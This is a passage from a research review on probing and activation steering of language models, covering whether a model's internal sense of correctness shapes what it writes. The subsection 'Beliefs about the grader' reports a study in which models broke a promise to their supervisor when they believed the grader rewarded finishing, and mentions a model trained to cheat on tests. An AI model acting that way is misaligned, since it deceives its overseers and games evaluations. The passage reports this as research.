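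This is the best evidence that judging can change a great deal while the representation of the text stays nearly the same. It fits a readout that is separate from the knowledge it draws on. But the experiment measured only verdicts and probes, so it did not test whether the model with correct labels also began to write differently, for instance in a style it would now classify as human. The model also judged a text's origin, which is different from judging whether an answer is correct.

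### Beliefs about the grader

Reinforcement learning can also make what a model writes depend more on what it believes a judge wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. For one copy, the documents claimed that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and for the other they claimed the reverse. In a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor, a late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and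 24%. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader generally grew during training. Responses to documents about other authorities changed little, so the growth was not just a result of the model absorbing documents better. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. The study measured only behaviour, and a model's belief about what a grader rewards need not involve the features with which it would judge an answer itself.

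## What happens to the writing when the evaluation signal is changed

Researchers use steering to test whether changing the signal that a network judges with also changes what it writes. The results depend on where they found the steering vector and where they applied it:

| | Applied while the model judges | Applied while the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Found while the model read or judged supplied text | Makes a verifier stricter or more lenient | Made older models more truthful on questions that invite misconceptions, with little effect in newer ones |
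| Found in the model's own answers | Makes a model accept wrong attempts at a number puzzle | No reliable improvement in code, medicine, logic or arithmetic |

The upper right cell is the most direct test of sharing, because the vector is derived from the network reading answers and then applied while it writes them. Most of the evidence in that cell comes from one method, published in 2023.

### How a steering experiment works

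To steer a model towards "correct", researchers typically do the following:

1. They find a direction for "correct", usually the difference between the average states for right and wrong answers, or else a probe's weights or a sparse autoencoder feature.
2. They choose the layers and tokens at which to add the vector, by trying several on questions they won't use in the final test.
3. They choose the strength in the same way. A weak push does nothing, and a very strong one produces nonsense.
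4. They compare the steered answers with unsteered ones and with answers steered by a random vector of equal size.

Steering a model with a random vector can have a sizeable effect. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model towards or away from social events in stories. A random vector alone lowered the measure of social events by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and by 7.8 at a higher one. But at the lower strength, the chosen direction raised the measure by 23.7 points compared with the random vector, and reversing it lowered the measure by 17.8. A single random vector is a limited control, because another might have a different effect.

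### Three outcomes that look alike

If researchers push a model's activations towards "correct" while it is working on a problem, the model may say that its answer is right, stop working, or write a better answer. Only a better answer shows that the signal guides the writing, but the other outcomes can also raise a score. A model that stops sooner has fewer chances to abandon a right answer, so its accuracy can rise even if none of its attempts improve. Similarly, a model that is judging solutions will catch more errors if it rejects more of them, even if it is no better at telling good solutions from bad ones.

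In CountDown, steering the model towards "solved" made it accept wrong results and sometimes stop, but the calculations it wrote before judging them stayed the same. Steering along the confidence direction in Gemma 3 27B also raised or lowered the model's ratings of answers, but those answers were already in the prompt, so steering could not have improved them.

### Making a judge stricter

In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) steered verifier models that check mathematics step by step. The verifier reads a problem and a solution, writes a paragraph about each step, then names the first wrong step or reports that there is none. The researchers suspected that the model leans towards accepting or rejecting a step before writing about it, so they looked for this tendency at the paragraph break just before each paragraph.

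They had the verifier check 500 faulty solutions 16 times each, and kept those on which it sometimes found the faulty step and sometimes approved everything. The strictness vector is

d(strict) = average state before a correct rejection − average state before a wrong acceptance

Both averages come from the same solutions, so the difficulty of the problems can explain little of the difference. A leniency vector came from 500 correct solutions in the same way. To steer, the researchers added a vector d to the state h at every paragraph break and restored the state's original length:

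h′ = |h| · (h + αd) / |h + αd|

In Qwen3-8B, the effect was strongest around layer 22 of 36. On competition problems, the strictness vector reduced missed errors by up to 33.3%, and the leniency vector reduced false alarms by up to 56.5%. But a stricter verifier also rejected more correct solutions, and a more lenient one missed more errors.

Steering also changed what the verifier wrote. In one example, without steering, it approved a step containing a wrong sum. With the strictness vector, it wrote that −16 + 100 is 84, not 69, and derived the right expression. The same vector is used for every problem, so it can't contain that sum. It probably made the verifier start a paragraph about an error, and the verifier then did the arithmetic itself. On a correct step, the vector could make the verifier look for an error that isn't there.

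To avoid this trade-off, Zhou and colleagues built VerifySteer. A small classifier estimates from the model's hidden states whether the solution is correct. VerifySteer then adds the strictness vector if the solution looks wrong and the leniency vector if it looks right. It adds nothing when the classifier is uncertain, or at paragraph breaks where the hidden state already points in the chosen direction. The table compares each verifier with and without VerifySteer. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the two preceding columns, and the ProcessBench figures are averages over four sets of problems.

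| Verifier and benchmark | Finds the first error | Accepts a correct solution | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, ProcessBench | 16.0% → 19.1% | 60.5% → 68.8% | 25.1 → 29.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, ProcessBench | 60.6% → 63.7% | 83.2% → 83.7% | 69.9 → 72.3 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning, Hard2Verify | 18.0% → 21.5% | 78.6% → 76.2% | 29.1 → 33.4 |
| FARE-20B, Hard2Verify | 28.5% → 37.3% | 76.2% → 81.0% | 41.5 → 51.1 |

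In three of the four cases both abilities improved, which a shift towards strictness or leniency alone could not achieve. Some of the gain may come from the classifier, which was trained on labelled solutions and determines the direction of steering. Using the classifier's score to adjust the final verdict directly, without steering, would show how much of the gain it accounts for. The main comparisons also lack a control with a random vector of equal size. The vectors were derived from judging and applied to judging, so the results don't show whether the same steering would help the model solve a problem.

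### A classification and a wager

A direction that affects what a model says about a situation may not affect what the model decides to do. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested this with a distinction from economics. People take different risks after a gain or loss that exists only on paper than after one they have realised, for instance by selling. The experiment applies steering to both a classification and a choice, but it does not test the quality of answers.

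The researchers computed a direction for "realised" at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B from 756 matched pairs of prompts. In 80.6% of the pairs about casinos and finance, the realised version scored higher along this direction. The researchers then steered the model on those prompts.

When the model classified each case, adding the direction raised the share labelled "realised" from 14.0% to 19.8%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 12.0%. Accuracy stayed near 52%. When the model chose a wager of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, adding the direction raised the average by 7 to 15 francs, and subtracting it also raised the average, by about 12 francs. The median change was zero at every steering strength.

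Walsh and Barkett conclude that the model represents the distinction without using it to choose a wager. The comparison with classification is weaker than it looks, because some classification prompts contained the instruction twice, and the direction used for classification came from a different set of prompts. The researchers also read the classifications from the probabilities of two labels but the wagers from the numbers the model wrote. A small shift in probability could therefore change some classifications without changing most wagers. Computing the expected wager from the model's probabilities would make the comparison fairer.

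### Inference-Time Intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) found directions in a model's activations as it read supplied answers, then applied them while it wrote its own. They ran LLaMA-7B on 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions invite common misconceptions, and trained a probe on each attention head's output at the last token. The best probe classified answers as true or false with 83.3% accuracy.

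They selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model wrote, they shifted the output z of each of these heads at every token:

z′ = z + α · σ · θ

Here θ is the direction from the average false answer to the average true one, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activity along it. The strength α was usually 15 or 20, a very large push. The results on TruthfulQA were:

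| Model | True and informative | True | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% → 42.3% | 31.6% → 45.1% | 25.7% → 28.8% |
| Alpaca | 32.5% → 65.1% | 32.7% → 66.6% | 27.8% → 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 51.5% → 74.0% | 55.6% → 88.6% | 33.3% → 38.9% |

The main score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, because a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by always writing "I have no comment". Dividing the first column by the second gives the informativeness. Vicuna's informativeness fell from 93% to 84%, so some of its gain in truthfulness came from saying less. Alpaca's informativeness hardly changed.

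Multiple-choice accuracy, which depends on the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers, rose by only 3 to 6 points. Steering therefore changed what the models wrote far more than how often they ranked a true answer first. It may have made them more likely to contradict popular beliefs without giving them better access to facts.

A random direction scored only 31.2% in LLaMA-7B, but the random push also disturbed the model much less than the truthful one. On ordinary web text, it changed the next-token probabilities by a KL divergence of 0.02, compared with 0.27 for the truthful direction. A fairer control would increase the random push until it disturbed the model as much as the truthful push did.

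Li and colleagues also found that the best direction for a probe was not the best one for steering. Steering along the direction of the probe's weights, which best separates true from false answers, raised the score to only 34.8%, while steering along the difference between averages raised it to 42.3%. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) found the same in a model that answers questions about images. Steering along a direction other than the probe's raised that model's accuracy on questions about vertical position from 58.5% to 79%. But accuracy rose by about 19 points even when the researchers replaced the picture with a blank grey one, so the gain can't have depended on what the picture showed. Better answers under steering therefore don't prove that the model uses the information a probe finds.

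Later tests of Inference-Time Intervention on chat models found little benefit. In *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026), the intervention raised LLaMA2-7B-Chat's truthfulness from 56.4% to 57.6% and its informativeness from 25.6% to 27.8%. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Sun (2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 100 questions. With the intervention, 56% of its answers were both true and informative, versus 59% without it, a difference well within chance. Sun tried only strengths of 0.5, 1 and 5, so a stronger intervention might have had more effect.

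Steering can still help such models. *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025) learned its activation shift without probes and outperformed Inference-Time Intervention, raising the combined score of Llama2-chat-13B from 51.9% to 60.7%. But in Sun's tests, asking Llama-3-8B-Instruct to reason before answering raised its score from 61% to 73%.

Inference-Time Intervention is thus some evidence that a direction found in supplied answers can affect what a model writes. It is weaker evidence about judging, because the model was not asked to judge the answers it read, and Poulis and colleagues found that asking for a judgment can change the truth direction.

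### Directions from a model's own answers

A direction derived from a model's own right and wrong answers might work better for steering its writing. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for one in Gemma-2-2b, which solved 29.9% of a set of short Python problems. They examined sparse autoencoder features at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code.

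One feature predicted failure with an F1 score of 0.821, and Tahimic and Cheng suggest using it as an alarm. But about 70% of the programs were wrong, so an alarm that always goes off would have an F1 of

2 × 0.701 × 1 / (0.701 + 1) = 0.824

The feature's AUC of about 0.6 is a better measure of its performance. It flags 98.5% of the failures, and 70.3% of the problems it flags are failures, which together imply that it flags about 98% of all problems.

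Tahimic and Cheng steered with a different feature, which was active more often on problems the model solved. This fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 problems, it would fix about 28 programs and break about 44. They recommend steering only when the alarm predicts an error, but at its current threshold, the alarm would exempt hardly any correct programs from steering.

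They also altered the model's weights so that it could no longer write along the steering direction. This broke 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% for a control feature. The altered model often wrote comments or nothing at all. The direction therefore seems necessary for producing any code, so the result is little evidence about whether it carries an evaluation. Switching off the value coordinates in Qwen2.5-7B raised a similar doubt.

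Lack of knowledge can't explain every failure. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to steer Llama-3.1-8B away from occasional errors on medical questions it answered correctly in at least 6 of 10 attempts. A probe could tell these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, although always guessing the larger group would give 66.7%. On 1,273 questions, 29 ways of steering left accuracy about the same. Steering along a more general direction from wrong answers to right ones lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. The same software could steer the model's refusals, so a programming error is unlikely to be the cause.

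Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a network of 3 million parameters on a version of CountDown with six numbers. The model can write BACK to undo a move, and a program can determine after each move whether the target is still reachable. The researchers obtained steering vectors from probes, from differences between averages, and by directly optimising a vector to make right answers more probable. On 256 test problems, the optimised vector at best fixed five answers and spoiled three, while a difference between averages at best fixed five and spoiled four. Steering changed how much the model wrote and how often it went back, but did not reliably improve its answers.

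*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studies a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same 48 layers four times per token. On logic problems, a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, predicted success with an AUC of 0.758. Kirin then tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction, using probes from earlier work on this model, but none consistently improved the answers.

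One of these methods used an adapter, a small added network trained by reinforcement learning to push the activations. On 12 held-out tasks with four answers each, 23 of the 48 answers were correct with the adapter (0.479), 22 with a random direction (0.458) and 21 without steering (0.438). The adapter's lead could be due to chance, but a test this small could also miss a useful effect. The pushes were also very weak, and Kirin applied them only at the last token of the prompt. Kirin mentions a contrary result from *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), where steering along the typical path of a solution helped with long problems.

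Signals that don't work for steering can still help decide which answers to trust. When Kirin accepted only the 70% of answers that a probe rated highest, 92.6% were correct, compared with 88.4% when it selected answers using only surface features such as length.

### Why a readable signal may fail as a lever

The probe may track something that only correlates with right answers. On a second set of logic problems, Kirin found that token probabilities and simple features of the question predicted success about as well as the hidden states. When comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe picked the right one 74% of the time. But it succeeded mainly when the wrong answer came earlier in the text than the right one, so it may detect that the model is about to answer hastily. Pushing the model away from haste might make it write more without improving its reasoning.

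The signal may also arise too late to affect the writing. In the six-number puzzle, the probes' AUC reached 0.94 only after the model had written its solution. Liu's probe read the state after a finished answer, and a probe for the same errors at the end of the question was only 54.4% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. In the "5 + 8" experiments, copying a late state to an earlier layer helped three of the four models, so lateness can be an obstacle.

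Another possibility is that later layers don't use the signal, as Walsh and Barkett suspect for the wager. Erasing the signal can test this. When Liu erased the direction for the errors, accuracy fell by 3.6 points, while ten random erasures raised it by 0.3 points on average. The model seems to use something along that direction. Liu argues that the direction overlaps with computations needed to answer the question, so pushing activations along it disturbs them.

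Finally, knowing that an answer is wrong does not supply the right one. A fixed vector v is the same for every question. If it acts mainly through the last layers, it changes the score of each possible token t by roughly the same amount everywhere:

change in score ≈ α · (v · uₜ)

where uₜ is the vector that the unembedding uses for t. This can make "invalid" more probable in every prompt, which helps a judge that is too lenient. It can't make "form" more probable after a question about hares and "Paris" more probable after one about the Eiffel Tower. A fixed push should therefore help writing mainly where many mistakes lean the same way, as they do on TruthfulQA. In earlier layers, the same push could have different effects on different questions, for instance by strengthening a comparison, so the argument has exceptions.

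### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could separate these explanations by steering one model at three different moments. They would have it answer each short question 20 times, to find out which questions it can sometimes get right. They would then compute a direction from its verdicts on supplied answers and apply it in three ways:

- towards "wrong" while the model judges an answer in a separate prompt
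- towards "right" just before the model writes an answer
- towards "wrong" just after it has written a wrong answer, with freedom to continue

Only effects greater than those of random vectors that disturb the model equally would count. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Verdict on a supplied answer | Answer written after the push | Continuation after a wrong answer |
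|---|---|---|---|
| The probe follows a correlate | No change | No better | No correction |
| The signal arises too late | Changes | No better | The model often corrects itself |
| Later layers ignore it during writing | Changes | No better | The model keeps its answer |
| The model lacks the right answer | Changes | No better | The model gives another wrong answer |
| Writing uses the same signal | Changes | Better | The model often corrects itself |

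If the model lacks the right answer, the push should produce corrections on questions it can sometimes answer and new errors on the rest. VerifySteer's strictness and leniency vectors would be good candidates for this experiment because they already strongly affect verdicts, and the same Qwen3 models can also solve mathematics problems.
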